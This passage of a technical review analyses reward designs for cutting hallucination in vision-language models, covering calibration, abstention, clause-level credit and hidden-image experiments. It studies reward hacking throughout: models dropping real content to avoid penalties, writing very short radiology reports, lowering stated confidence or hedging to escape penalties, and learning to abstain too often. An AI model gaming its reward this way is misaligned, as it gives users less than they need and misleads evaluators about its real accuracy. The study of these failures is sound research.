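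An independent test raises a broader doubt about whether VL-Calibration makes a model's confidence depend on its visual description. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visual description in a response with a different one, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in the model's confidence. The confidence of the 4-billion-parameter VL-Calibration model hardly changed in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the untrained model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VL-Calibration, because it averages the change over both confidences and a new description might reasonably affect only one. The difference was also smaller at 8 billion parameters (70–79% against 64–73%).

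In a second test, Yang and colleagues hid the model's own description and reasoning just before it reported its confidence. The untrained models' confidence fell by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, while that of the VL-Calibration models rose by 0.01 to 0.02. The VL-Calibration models seem to estimate their chance of success from the image and the question, without checking the description they wrote. Confidence estimated this way can have an excellent ECE, but it gives little warning that one claim in the description is false.

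### VES-RFT: rewarding a drop in uncertainty

VL-Calibration rewards an accurate report of certainty. Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, another method from 2026, reward the certainty itself if it comes from the image. They define a decision z, such as yes or no to "Is there a racket in the image?", and measure how much the image reduces its entropy:

ΔH = H(z without the image) − H(z with the image)

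If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 without the image and 0.95 with it, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so ΔH is 0.49. According to an online summary of *VES-RFT*, a rise in entropy gives a reward of zero, not a penalty.

The model would earn 0.49 even if there were no racket, so Hou and colleagues add a second reward from an automatic check. For yes-or-no questions, this reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For captions, *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* gives it as 1 minus both CHAIR rates, with negative values raised to zero. One invented object makes a single caption's per-caption rate 1 and its check reward 0. A caption with no invented objects gets a check reward of 1, even if it is as vague as "A person outdoors".

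The formulas also suggest that the entropy reward does nothing on yes-or-no questions. The software calculates it from the probabilities at the first answer token, before the model has chosen an answer, so every response in a group gets the same amount. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, which cancels the reward. The reward can still affect captions, where it depends on the caption's text. This fits the ablation in the summary of *VES-RFT*, where removing the entropy reward lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions by only 0.9 points but raised its share of captions with an invented object from 42.8% to 47.6%.

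These are the main results, with coverage measured on AMBER, a captioning benchmark with detailed object annotations.

| | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per caption | 55.6% → 42.8% | 37.0% → 28.7% |
| CHAIR per object | 15.8% → 14.0% | 9.4% → 7.3% |
| Coverage | 51.6% → 50.6% | 52.3% → 50.3% |
| POPE accuracy | 82.0% → 87.0% | 84.8% → 88.9% |

The models made fewer errors and lost only a little coverage. But training used the same CHAIR software as the test, so the results provide little evidence about errors outside CHAIR's 80 categories. The supplementary materials list a jump in Qwen's POPE F1 from 70.9 to 85.6, which can't be right. Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", so a model with an accuracy of 84.8% must have an F1 of at least about 82. The four-point gain in accuracy is more believable.

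### SAVOR: a confidence for each visual claim

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, train the model to attach a confidence cₘ to each phrase about the image, as well as one to the whole answer. Unlike VL-Calibration, SAVOR checks the phrases against something external, such as object annotations or text recognition. With vₘ = 1 for a supported phrase and 0 for an unsupported one, the reward for M phrases is

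R_span = −(1/M) Σ (cₘ − vₘ)²

The software adds this to the reward for the whole response with a weight of 0.2, so "racket" gets the same advantage as every other word. Suppose a response contains three phrases, and the model is fully confident in the two correct ones. If its confidence in the incorrect "racket" is 0.9, the reward falls by 0.054. At 0.1 confidence it falls by less than 0.001, so the model can keep the racket and avoid nearly all of the penalty by lowering its stated confidence. It can also dilute the penalty by adding easy phrases. With nine correct phrases in the response, the racket at 0.9 confidence lowers the reward by only 0.016. The main reward separately discourages invented objects in captions, through CHAIR.

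After training, SAVOR also rechecks any answer with confidence below 0.5 by cropping the image to the region with the most attention and rerunning the question. If the new confidence is also below 0.5, the output is "I am not sure." The table shows results for InternVL3-8B. The MMHal-Bench score runs from 0 to 6, and the ECE is for POPE's hardest questions.

| | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench | ECE |
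|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.2 | 71.5 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| GRPO without confidence rewards | 90.9 | 78.2 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
| SAVOR | 92.4 | 80.5 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| Without phrase confidences | 92.2 | 77.4 | 4.73 | 0.096 |
| Without the abstention reward | 92.3 | 80.2 | 4.35 | 0.088 |
| Without the second look | 90.5 | 78.6 | 4.62 | 0.085 |

On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 8.3 with GRPO to 6.2 with SAVOR, and from 7.2 to 5.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Ding and colleagues don't report coverage.

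Ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate but also more overconfident, and SAVOR corrects the overconfidence. SAVOR's other gains depend heavily on the second look. Without the second look, SAVOR does slightly worse than GRPO on POPE and barely better on the other two tests. The phrase confidences seem to help with AMBER's captions, where removing them worsens the result by 3.1 points.

### Giving up as a way to avoid the penalty

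VL-Calibration's reward contains an incentive to give up on hard questions. Suppose the model has probability p of answering correctly and reports Φ = p. Leaving out the visual term, its expected reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This expected reward is negative whenever p is below one half, and −0.125 at p = 0.25. If the model writes "I can't tell" with zero confidence, the answer counts as wrong and the reward is 0. Abstaining therefore earns more than attempting an answer whenever the model is more likely wrong than right. RLCR gives the calibration term a weight of 1 instead of 2, which makes the expected reward p², so attempting an answer never earns less than abstaining.

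The incentive to give up is small, and accuracy rose even on MathVision, where the smaller model gets fewer than half of the questions right. The model apparently didn't learn to give up often, but Xiao and colleagues don't count non-answers. Reducing the weight to 1 would remove the incentive.

A model can learn to abstain too often when abstention is an action with its own fixed reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained a text-only Llama model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It abstained on 53.6% of a set of factual questions and answered 34.9% correctly, whereas the same model rewarded only for correct answers got 56.3% right. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and GRPO always favours abstaining in those groups. The KL penalty may not prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention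 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions the penalty's corrective effect weakens as the model stops answering. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Unlike a fixed abstention reward, SAVOR's depends on the group's accuracy. After weighting, "I am not sure." receives 0.25 if fewer than 40% of the responses in the group are correct, and −0.15 otherwise. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct receives about p² from accuracy and calibration. At p = 0.3 that is 0.09, so abstaining scores higher, but at p = 0.6 it is 0.36, so answering scores higher. The reward shouldn't lead to blanket refusal, although it still favours abstaining in groups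 with only wrong answers and abstentions.

Ding and colleagues don't report how often SAVOR abstains. SAVOR needed a second look for 14.2% of prompts, which limits how often that step can end in "I am not sure", but the model can also abstain straight away. Removing the abstention reward lowered the MMHal-Bench score below GRPO's, so part of SAVOR's improvement there probably comes from declining to answer, which is the right response to some of the benchmark's questions.

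Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always give an answer and a confidence, with rewards for accuracy and calibration, and having the deployed system withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. VL-Calibration already has this structure, apart from the weight of 2. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, also found that it helps to separate the decision to abstain from answering. A small classifier with a threshold, added to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctly abstained on 74.05% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 answers that had been correct. A method that fine-tuned the model to abstain reached 64.65% and lost 62.

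## Captions and medical reports: fewer errors or simply fewer claims?

A captioning model can avoid penalties for invented objects by mentioning less. When ESREAL's reward consisted only of penalties for individual wrong words, its captions shrank to minimal text. Papers on several later methods report fewer invented objects but don't measure whether the captions also leave out more of what is in the image.

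*Beyond Saying Less* shows how large this loss can be. Before training, detailed descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B contained 41.6 separate facts on average. Training against hallucination with GRPO lowered the average to 31.7, and DAPO lowered it to 24.3. The paper's own method, SCAPO, scores each clause separately and kept the average close to its original level.

### SCAPO: a score for each clause

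SCAPO checks captions against a list of the objects in each training image. The researchers started from words the model often used and reduced them to 160 object labels, covering 894 words and phrases. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged whether each object was visible in each of 5,000 photographs. For every label, the researchers checked 30 of these judgements by hand and revised the instructions until a new sample of 30 contained no errors. This standard is fairly loose, since a label judged wrongly 5% of the time would still pass about one check in five.

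During training, software splits each caption into clauses and looks up the objects in them. With the published settings, a clause scores:

- −1 if it names any object that isn't in the image
- +1 if all its objects are in the image and at least one is new to the caption
- 0 if it only repeats objects the caption has already mentioned
- −0.1 if it names no object on the list

Every token in the clause gets this score as its advantage. SCAPO doesn't compare responses with one another or use a value function, so an error in one clause doesn't affect the credit given to other clauses. Unlike Perceval, it also penalises an error that appears in every response in a group.

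Every word in the clause "holding a racket near a bench" gets −1, including "bench", even though only the racket is invented. This does little harm over many samples. Once the model has written "racket", the clause scores −1 however it continues, so the updates don't favour any particular continuation. "Holding" gets −1 when a racket follows and +1 when a real object follows, so training discourages it only if it is usually followed by an invented object.

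The scores also create some less desirable incentives. Naming a second object can't raise a clause's score above +1 but can lower it to −1, so the safest clause names exactly one object. A true clause about something not on the list scores −0.1, and about a third of the clauses in the captions sampled for training named no listed object. On average, the model scores higher by naming a listed object that has only a 46% chance of being there than by writing a clause that names none.

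### More real objects, about as many invented ones

The researchers combine coverage and accuracy (the share of named objects that are real) into one score, their harmonic mean. They trained the GRPO and DAPO models on the same object annotations as SCAPO, but trained the DPO model on pairs of responses.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AMBER | MSCOCO, 80 labels | MSCOCO, 160 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
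| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

DAPO's score of 33.3 means its captions mentioned only about a fifth of the listed objects in the images. SCAPO did best on all three tests, and the two components of its score show where the improvement came from. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Test | Named objects that are invented | Coverage | Invented objects per 100 real objects in the images |
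|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% | 3.3 → 3.7 |
| MSCOCO, 80 labels | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% | 11.4 → 11.4 |
| MSCOCO, 160 labels | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% | 6.8 → 7.2 |

SCAPO's captions mention many more real objects than before and about as many invented ones, so the error rate falls only because the total number of objects grows. Giving readers more information with about the same number of errors is a real improvement, but it doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that SCAPO substantially reduces unsupported content. MMHal-Bench provides better evidence of fewer errors, as the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six answers out of 96.

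Some of the extra coverage reflects the object list used in training. Training SCAPO with MSCOCO's 80 labels raised coverage of those objects to 78.8%, but raised coverage of the 160 labels only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain on AMBER is more convincing because AMBER has its own annotations. SCAPO also helped the newer Qwen3-VL, but by less, raising its combined score on AMBER from 76.0 to 78.8.

### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

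SCAPO differs from ordinary GRPO in which tokens it credits, but it also explicitly rewards naming real objects. Either change could stop a model from saying less. For an image of eight objects, one caption might name six objects, two of which are wrong, while another names only two, both correct.

| | Six objects, two wrong | Two objects, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of named objects that are real (1 − CHAIRi) | 0.67 | 1 |
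| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1, the harmonic mean of the two | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GRPO advantage if the reward is 1 − CHAIRi | −1 | +1 |
| GRPO advantage if the reward is F1 | +1 | −1 |
| SCAPO, with one object per clause | +1 for four clauses, −1 for two | +1 for both clauses |

A reward based on CHAIR scores the short caption higher, so GRPO discourages the longer one, including its four correct objects. If the reward is F1, the longer caption scores higher, and GRPO reinforces its two invented objects along with the correct ones. SCAPO treats the correct and incorrect clauses differently.

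Nguyen and colleagues tested the first two rewards with PPO. They froze InstructBLIP's weights and trained only 20 vectors placed before the prompt. They gave the reward for the whole caption at the last token, and only the KL penalty applied at every token.

| Reward | Named objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% |
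| 1 − CHAIRi | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| F1 | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

The model exploited the CHAIR reward by leaving out more than two thirds of the real objects it used to name. The F1 reward removed nearly as many errors and kept almost all of the coverage. So a reward for the whole response can reduce invention without losing much content, at least in a model that invents as much as InstructBLIP. These figures come from one run of each method. The captions also became shorter, from 110 to 81 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of invented and redundant detail, but coverage includes only 80 object categories, so it can't show whether other correct details were lost too.

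F1 worked less well in *Beyond Saying Less*. Rewarding whole responses only for a low hallucination rate cut that rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding F1 instead raised coverage, but it also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

The formula for F1 helps explain this. If a caption names M objects, of which C are correct, and the image contains N, then

F1 = 2C / (M + N)

Naming one more object raises the expected F1 whenever the object's chance of being in the image is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.75, that threshold is 37.5%. Many of the objects InstructBLIP invented probably fell below the threshold, so rewarding F1 made them less likely to be named. Qwen2.5-VL already named fewer doubtful objects, so it had more room to add uncertain ones.

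SCAPO's clause scores seem to limit such guesses, but assigning credit to smaller units doesn't always help. A variant that assigned credit to individual objects was unstable, and its hallucination rate rose along with coverage. The researchers think this variant breaks up units of meaning. A related explanation is that it neither rewards nor penalises phrases such as "holding a", after which the model has to name an object.

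It is unclear how much of SCAPO's improvement over GRPO comes from where it places credit. The researchers say that the runs differ only in how they compute advantages, but they don't give the formula for the score GRPO gave each whole response. A run that gave every token the sum of SCAPO's clause scores would settle the question.

Tests of SCAPO's individual rules give little evidence on whether it reduces errors or simply makes fewer claims. Removing the penalty for clauses without objects raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 33.3% to 34.4%, a difference of one question. MMHal-Bench also doesn't measure coverage, which that penalty is meant to protect.

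### Hedging instead of leaving things out

A model can also mention a doubtful object but hedge, for example by writing "possibly a racket" or "a racket or an umbrella", which makes the claim harder to mark as wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a captioning method that specifically penalises such hedging.

The method compares the model's caption with a second caption of the same image, written by Gemini-3-Pro. A judge, also Gemini-3-Pro, lists the points on which the two differ, checks each one against the image and records any errors. Invented details count as the most severe errors, followed by omissions and then flaws of style. If the judge finds D differences and the model's weighted errors add up to E, one version of the reward is

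R = 1 − E / (w·D)

where w is the weight of the most severe kind of error. Another version measures the model's errors relative to those in Gemini's caption. In both, GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, so the detailed list of errors never reaches particular words.

The weights control the balance between invention and omission. The developers trained Qwen3-VL-32B with the relative version and tested it on 160 images.

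| Weights for style, omission and invention | Invented details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first and last rows, the captions lose two invented details for each additional fact they leave out. When the judge instead gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, the model learned to write much shorter captions that left out more, even though the instructions listed coverage as a criterion. Without a second caption for comparison, this reward lowered the model's object-counting score on a captioning benchmark from 44.1 to 31.1, while the version that compared two captions raised it from 44.1 to 49.8.

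The judge treats a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim. A further penalty depends only on the number of hedging expressions, n:

R′ = R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − q))

The free allowance, q, is one hedge per 90 words, rounded down, so a 200-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. With five hedges, it keeps 74% of its reward.

This penalty cut hedging expressions from 1.75% of all words to 0.89%, or from 3.5 to 1.8 in a 200-word caption, so the model hedges about as often as it can without being penalised. The number of errors hardly changed, with invented details falling from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rising from 0.76 to 0.80, so the extra hedges probably weren't hiding many mistakes. The comparison has no figure from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much hedging the reward had caused.

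Counting words from a list is a crude way to detect hedging. The list includes "about" and "around", so "trees around the house" may count as a hedge. The penalty also applies when the image is unclear and "possibly" is accurate. It can therefore train a model to leave out its uncertainty, whereas VL-Calibration trains a model to report it.

Missing facts are harder to judge than invented details. When GPT-5.2 repeated the Gemini judge's evaluation, the two models' counts for each caption had a correlation of 0.54 for invented details but only 0.33 for missing facts. Agreement with human judgement was stronger, as three experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 Gemini labels they checked. But Gemini also produced both the training reward and the main test results, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it scores captions.

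### Errors in the middle, vagueness at the end

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a caption contain the errors. The researchers split detailed human descriptions into single claims and had a language model check each generated caption against them. A sentence counts as supported if it matches a claim, contradicted if it conflicts with claims and matches none, and generic if it does neither. The table averages the results of six captioning models on 198 images, giving more weight to visual details.

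| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Errors are most common in the middle of a caption, where the models add finer details. Near the end, the models increasingly write sentences such as "The overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant." A penalty on ungrounded words has no effect on such a sentence, because no word in it is clearly false. If the penalty mainly discourages the details in the middle, it could make captions more vague. SCAPO's reward of −0.1 for clauses without objects is one way to discourage vagueness, although Gunjal and colleagues found that penalising subjective remarks can lead a model to make things up instead.

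A sentence could also count as generic because it describes something true that the human description left out, but this seems uncommon. Two volunteers examined about 100 generic sentences from the last quarters of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions and judged 88% to be filler, 8% correct details and 4% errors.

Hu and colleagues then trained that model with a reward called PAGER. It adds points for supported claims, subtracts half as much for contradicted ones, and gives a bonus for supported details in the middle half of the caption. It also penalises generic sentences in the last quarter and text beyond a length limit, which is higher for images whose human descriptions contain more claims. Although the terms refer to particular parts of the caption, GRPO combines them into one advantage for the whole response.

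| Last quarter of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| PAGER | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| Rewards that grow steadily towards the end | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |

These figures count all sentences equally. PAGER reduced both vagueness and error. The simpler reward in the last row removed slightly more vagueness but left nearly as many errors as before training, so the reward must discourage false detail as well as encourage later detail.

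PAGER's captions are also much longer. On one test set, the average length rose from 257 to 412 tokens, while the number of facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43. Each caption therefore contained about 14 facts on average both before and after training, but used 60% more text. On a second test set, length rose by 85% and the number of facts by about 16%. One published description of an arcade machine ends by noting that no people are present and that the description contains no speculation, which is safe but tells the reader almost nothing about the machine.

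People still seem to like the captions. Five volunteers ranked captions of 100 images from three trained models, and PAGER's received 78% of the first-place votes. However, the volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and the comparison didn't include the untrained model.

### How BALTO balances credit

PAGER needs a separate term to control length, whereas Li and colleagues designed BALTO, the text-only method described earlier, so that the credit itself wouldn't favour short or long answers. In Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, only 2.8% of the tokens were hallucinated on average, but 94.7% of the groups of eight responses included at least one response with an error.

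Penalties alone push a model towards fewer claims. With a fixed bonus for each correct token, the model can instead gain by adding another safe claim when it should stop, which leads to padding. BALTO offsets its penalty of −1 for each wrong token by giving each correct factual token

N₋ / N₊

where N₋ is the number of wrong factual tokens in the response and N₊ the number of correct ones. The table shows a response with 40 factual tokens, two of them wrong.

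| Method | Each wrong token | Each correct token | Total | Total after adding 20 correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Fixed bonus | −1 | +1 | +36 | +56 |
| BALTO | −1 | +0.053 | 0 | 0 |

After the padding, BALTO's bonus per correct token falls to 0.034 and the total stays at zero. A response without errors gets no credit, so training doesn't reward adding safe claims to it either.

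As a side effect, correct words get larger rewards in responses with more errors. If ten of the 40 tokens were wrong, each correct token would get 0.33 instead of 0.053. Balance also doesn't guarantee an informative answer, since BALTO's answers to the financial questions kept less content than FSPO's.

SCAPO's credit is unbalanced in the other direction. The captions sampled for its training averaged 3.5 supported clauses and 0.8 wrong ones, so rewards outweighed penalties by about four to one. If Li and colleagues are right, this should encourage padding. To limit padding, SCAPO gives no reward for repeated objects and a small penalty for clauses that name no object. The number of facts stayed steady, which suggests that these rules work, but the researchers don't report caption length.

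### Very short radiology reports

In a medical report, leaving out a finding can be as harmful as inventing one. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, using GRPO with one reward per report. They compared several rewards, including RadGraph-F1, which measures how well the clinical findings in the generated report, and the relations between them, match those in a radiologist's report.

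Training on RadGraph-F1 alone improved only RadGraph-F1 and led to very short reports, which Gundersen and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. An F1 score also penalises omissions, so including coverage in a reward doesn't always prevent a model from saying less. The earlier calculation suggests a possible reason. RadVLM's RadGraph-F1 was only 0.19 before reinforcement learning, so an extra item would raise the score only if it had more than about a 10% chance of matching the radiologist's report. A rare finding could fall below that threshold, as could a true one that the radiologist had described differently or left out.

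A broader reward, RadCliQ, worked better. It combines RadGraph-F1 with BERTScore, which measures how similar the two reports are in meaning, and CheXbert, which compares their diagnoses.

| RadVLM | Before | After training on RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | 19.0 | 25.8 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| CheXbert F1, all findings pooled | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| CheXbert F1, each condition weighted equally | 30.5 | 33.4 |
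| GREEN | 29.1 | 32.7 |

GREEN, another measure of clinical correctness, wasn't part of the reward, so its rise is a good sign. But GREEN can give longer reports higher scores, so it is an imperfect check on a method that may change length. The two CheXbert scores suggest that the model improved mostly on common conditions. The difference between their gains was larger when Gundersen and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen3-VL in the same way. Its pooled score rose by 12.1 points, but the score that weights all conditions equally rose by only 1.9.

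### Most of these studies didn't test fluency

The table shows what each of the five studies with images measured.

| Study | What receives its own credit | Errors | Coverage | Length | Overlap with a reference | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Saying Less* | each clause | invented objects, false facts | objects | number of facts | no | not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues | whole caption | invented objects | objects | tokens | BLEU, SPICE, BERTScore | not tested |
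| *ClaimDiff-RL* | whole caption | invented details | missing facts | during training | no | not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | whole caption | contradicted sentences | claims and visual elements | tokens | visual elements | only through general preference and variety of wording |
| Gundersen and colleagues | whole report | clinical findings | as part of F1 scores | during training | ROUGE-L, BERTScore | not tested |

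Hu and colleagues came closest to testing fluency. Some of their volunteers noticed formulaic phrasing in PAGER's captions, and the endings of different captions did become slightly more alike. But nobody rated grammar or naturalness separately from content.

Nguyen and colleagues warned that a reward for objects alone could turn captions into ungrammatical lists, and relied on the KL penalty to prevent this. BLEU rose from 1.1 to 1.5 and BERTScore from 85.8 to 86.9, but both scores also depend on content and length. The sample captions are more reassuring, since InstructBLIP often rambles and makes grammatical mistakes before this training and writes short, clear sentences after it. One of those sentences says that some zebras are standing on top of each other, an error that a reward based on objects can't detect.

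A fluency test would be especially useful for SCAPO because SCAPO's reward favours clauses that name a single object. A caption made up of such clauses could be accurate and complete but still read like a list.

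## Do the scores measure visual support? Experiments with hidden images, attention and reward hacking

Most token-level methods for reasoning models do not check words against the image. They use a signal from inside the model, such as visual dependence, entropy or attention, and their developers judge the methods by the share of correct final answers. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how well these signals and answers indicate that the model has read the image.

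### Reasoning models pay less attention to the image

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the model they were built on, using five tests of perception and hallucination. The reasoning models did worse at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. On four of the tests, the original model did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came second, and models first trained to copy written-out reasoning came last.

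*Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports HallusionBench scores for some of the same models. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.5%. MM-Eureka, trained only with reinforcement learning, scored 47.8%, while OpenVLThinker and R1-Onevision, which were both first trained to copy reasoning, scored 42.3% and 41.7%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Song and colleagues' DAPO run raised the HallusionBench score, and so did ordinary GRPO in two other experiments described below. Much of the damage may therefore come from the copied reasoning, which was often written by language models that never saw the image. Liu and colleagues compared finished models with different training data, so they call their conclusions about training data observational.

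They also found that reasoning models give less attention to the image and more to the instructions. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one.) Jian and colleagues found that after about 300 tokens, attention to the image had fallen to 20–30% of its initial level, and visual dependence had also fallen sharply.

A fall in attention to the image can be harmless. Once a model has copied the lengths of a triangle's sides into its text, it can do the algebra without using the image again. But in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B became worse at judging whether simple claims about an image were true as it reasoned. When they interrupted it at later points in its reasoning, its accuracy fell steadily and approached 50%, which is what guessing would give.

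Tian and colleagues also examined the wrong answers of Vision-R1, another reasoning model, and attributed 55% of them to perception errors. In about a third of those cases, the model gave the right answer if they stopped its reasoning early. They tried several stopping points and counted a right answer at any of them as a success, so some of these answers were probably right by chance. Showing the image again four times during the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points.

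### Hiding the images during training

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to read images, training without them should work much less well. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K geometry problems. One run replaced every image with a blank one, another used images from different problems, and a third kept the images but removed the conditions and questions from the text. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks, tested with the correct images and full text.

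| Training data | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Correct images and text | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Images from other problems | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Correct images, text removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

The smaller model kept about half of its gain without the correct images. The larger model kept 86% of its gain with blank images and did slightly better with wrong images than with the correct ones. This 0.7-point difference is between single runs, so it doesn't show that wrong images help. But the correct images clearly contributed little to the larger model's gain.

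A model can learn from problems with blank images because it still gets some of the answers right. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with blank images. Responses with sound algebra are presumably correct more often, so rewarding correct answers improves the algebra. Training may also teach the model to format its answers as required.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with three training runs per condition. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on some Geometry3K problems and tested it on others.

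| Training | Accuracy with test images | Accuracy without test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real images | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Text derived from the images | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| No images | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Grey images | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Training without visual information recovered 52% to 57% of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images recovered 78%. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because the smaller model recovered about the same share of the gain on problems where it had given a readable answer before training.

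The last column shows that the models trained without images lost most of their improvement when the image was missing at test time. So a model can depend on the image for its answer even though it learned nothing from images during training. This matters for every method that uses visual dependence, because high dependence after training doesn't show that training improved the model's vision.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues used plots of labelled points to find out which skills had changed. Training on Geometry3K with real images raised the model's accuracy at reading a value marked with an arrow by 14.3 percentage points, and training with grey images raised it by 13.8. When the model had to find a named point itself, accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points after real-image training, too little to rule out no change, and fell by 2.8 after grey-image training.

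Longer training made this worse. In two runs of 400 steps, with real images and a trainable image encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%, a loss that can't be seen from the Geometry3K score alone.

### Tasks that require looking

Ye, Jiang and colleagues then wrote a program that generates problems a model can't solve from the text alone. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In one image that point, K8, lies at (−1, −1), and in a second image it lies at (6, −1). The question is the same for both, so a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and gets at least one wrong.

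They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points, using ordinary GRPO and the same kind of reward for a correct, properly formatted answer. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on grey images produced essentially no gain. Over four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images finished an average of 35.4 percentage points ahead of those trained on grey images, with little variation between pairs.

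In another condition, the model saw the real images along with captions that let it work out the answers. Its training reward was almost perfect, as it was without captions. But when tested with the image alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for training without captions. A near-perfect training reward therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to find things in the image.

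The skill carried over to an older set of plots, where accuracy at finding named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. The training had little effect on reading tables, and Ye, Jiang and colleagues didn't test it on photographs. Training only on plots also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided that loss and still produced a gain of 27.5 percentage points on the 20-point plots, compared with 33.0 for plots alone. Training only on ordinary questions produced no gain on those plots.

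### What geometry scores can and can't show

VPPO, PIVOT and most of the related methods were trained on Geometry3K or ViRL39K and tested mainly on mathematics. Their reported gains may still depend on vision. Each method is compared with GRPO or DAPO trained on the same data, so any improvement that needs no images should also appear in the baseline. But the remaining two or three points could come from better perception, better algebra or more stable training, and accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't show which.

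Benchmarks also differ in how much they need the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues measure this with the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without it:

(accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with the image and 39.4% without it, where guessing gives 26.0%. It therefore kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy without the image. On BLINK, which tests basic visual skills, it kept 27%. Without subtracting chance, the figures would be almost identical, at 85% for MathVerse and 83% for BLINK.

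MathVision, which Min and colleagues used to evaluate Perceval, is an even weaker test of perception for small models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 18.2% on it with the images and 18.9% with blank ones. Perceval's three-point gains on MathVision are therefore poor evidence of better perception, at least for the smaller model.

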